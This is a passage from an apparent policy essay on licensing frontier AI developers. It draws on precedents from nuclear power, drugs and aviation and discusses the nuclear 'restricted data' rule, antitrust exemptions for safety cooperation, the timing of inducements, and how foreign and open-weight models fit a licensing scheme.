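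The 1954 Act gives the government something else to offer developers. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that some nuclear weapons information is "restricted data", which is legally secret from the moment anyone creates it, even from public sources. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had used no classified documents. By the same reasoning, a model that worked out a weapon design might reveal restricted data, and its developer might have broken the law. This federal rule may also preempt state laws on the same subject.

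That case is a weak precedent because the government dropped it after other publications printed similar material. But the legal risk is hard for developers to manage, because they cannot easily test a model for secrets they may not know. A license could come with government testing and a clear statement of what the developer must remove. Officials would have to limit who saw the results, since a list of dangerous answers would help someone building a weapon.

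### Antitrust relief for safety cooperation

Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if they do so for safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust cases may discourage useful cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information about dangers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause.

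Sharing safety information carries more antitrust risk for AI developers than it did for nuclear utilities, because AI developers compete for the same customers and most utilities did not. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

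Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration is suspicious of the companies' request, which Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

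In the example above, a third of the cost of the license came from rivals that did not wait, so letting developers wait together would make safety cheaper. But developers who meet to coordinate the wait could also agree to keep prices high or set standards that a new competitor could not afford. Customers would then pay more and have fewer products to choose from.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Members of another panel, in the Chamber's *The Prompt*, asked for the return of "safe harbor" guidance because lawyers need clear limits to cite. Guidance seems enough for sharing test results or warnings about stolen weights. An agreement to stop training is a harder case, but developers might not need one if Congress required them all to wait for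 a license, since each would then be stopping to comply with the law.

### Mandates for drugs and aircraft

Governments have often licensed existing industries without offering them anything in return. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required drug companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and companies had to comply if they wanted to stay in the business.

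The history of aviation is more mixed. Congress required licenses for pilots and aircraft in 1926, partly because the industry thought federal safety rules would reassure passengers. The government was also paying private companies to carry mail by air. From 1938 airlines needed federal permission to fly particular routes, and for forty years regulators admitted no new major airline. The established airlines accepted close regulation but gained protection from competition, which raised fares for passengers.

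The nuclear case is also a weaker precedent than it first appears for offering developers benefits in exchange for accepting a license. Reactor owners needed a license whether or not they took federal help, so the subsidies and indemnity were incentives to build reactors rather than to accept regulation. AI developers are already building models, so the government does not need to persuade them to build, which was the purpose of most of the nuclear incentives.

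At least one leading developer has asked for a mandate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He wants mandatory testing for several dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This fits the example, in which a mandatory license costs the developer less than a voluntary one when neither comes with offers. But Anthropic's leaked draft suggests that a company can support regulation in general while resisting the powers that would make it effective.

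David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, opposes any such agency. He called it "a DMV for AI," after the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses, and predicted that models would wait in long lines for approval and China would gain an advantage. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) counters that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. Delay is a real danger, as the AEC's growing backlog showed, but it is a reason to hire enough reviewers and set deadlines. Offering developers benefits for accepting a license would not speed up reviews.

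The better argument for inducements is political. Congress can legally impose a license without the companies' approval, but the companies can lobby against the bill, and a regulator with few experts will need their cooperation afterward. Inducements may also help if officials want safeguards before Congress is ready to act. In both cases the government should get something specific in return, such as early access to models or stronger security. Some offers, such as threat information and a fair hearing, are worth making even under a mandate because they improve the system with little downside. A liability limit is much harder to justify that way.

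### Timing the benefits

If the government grants a benefit before the duty takes effect, it has less to bargain with. Suppose the developer in the example receives all $240 million of benefits first and the government cannot take them back. Volunteering for the license would then cost the full $300 million, so the developer would refuse even if it were certain that a mandatory license costing it $200 million was coming later.

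Senator Anderson avoided this mistake in 1957 by putting his requirements for safety review and hearings into the indemnity bill. Congress also had to renew the indemnity to cover new reactors, which gave it later chances to improve the terms.

The Trump administration took the opposite order, attacking state laws before any federal duties existed. The FRONTIER Act puts federal duties and preemption in one bill but could still leave a gap, because it gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Preemption should therefore begin only when the federal rules take effect, and should end if Congress lets them lapse or a court strikes them down. The June draft had a version of this link, since its disclosure and audit duties would have lasted three years, as would its preemption.

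### Foreign developers and open-weight models

Incentives from the US government mean little to a developer that sells nothing in the United States, but the government has more influence over a foreign company that wants American customers. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model, and officials could enforce it by restricting access to the American market. That would not stop people in other countries from using an unlicensed model, including to attack American computers.

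In the 1950s, the United States offered reactor technology and fuel to countries that signed cooperation agreements. Hatz describes a similar plan by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace." Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. This could persuade a country that depends on imported chips to join, but it would have less effect on China, which is building its own chip industry and might see the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Hatz reports that scholars think the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international atomic control for much the same reason.

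A regulator can suspend a company's online service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded to thousands of computers. Most of the offers also suit developers of open-weight models badly. If the original developer were liable for every accident, it would have to insure against changes that strangers made to its model, and no insurer could inspect them all. The insurance requirement could then amount to a ban on publishing powerful models.

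If an open-weight model were licensed, most of the license's conditions would have to apply before the weights were published. The government could offer free testing, including for nuclear secrets. If a developer's model passed, the government could also shield the developer from liability for later changes to the model that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Small developers and university laboratories might welcome this because they cannot afford such tests. A company that published its weights abroad could ignore the offer, and Americans could still download the model.
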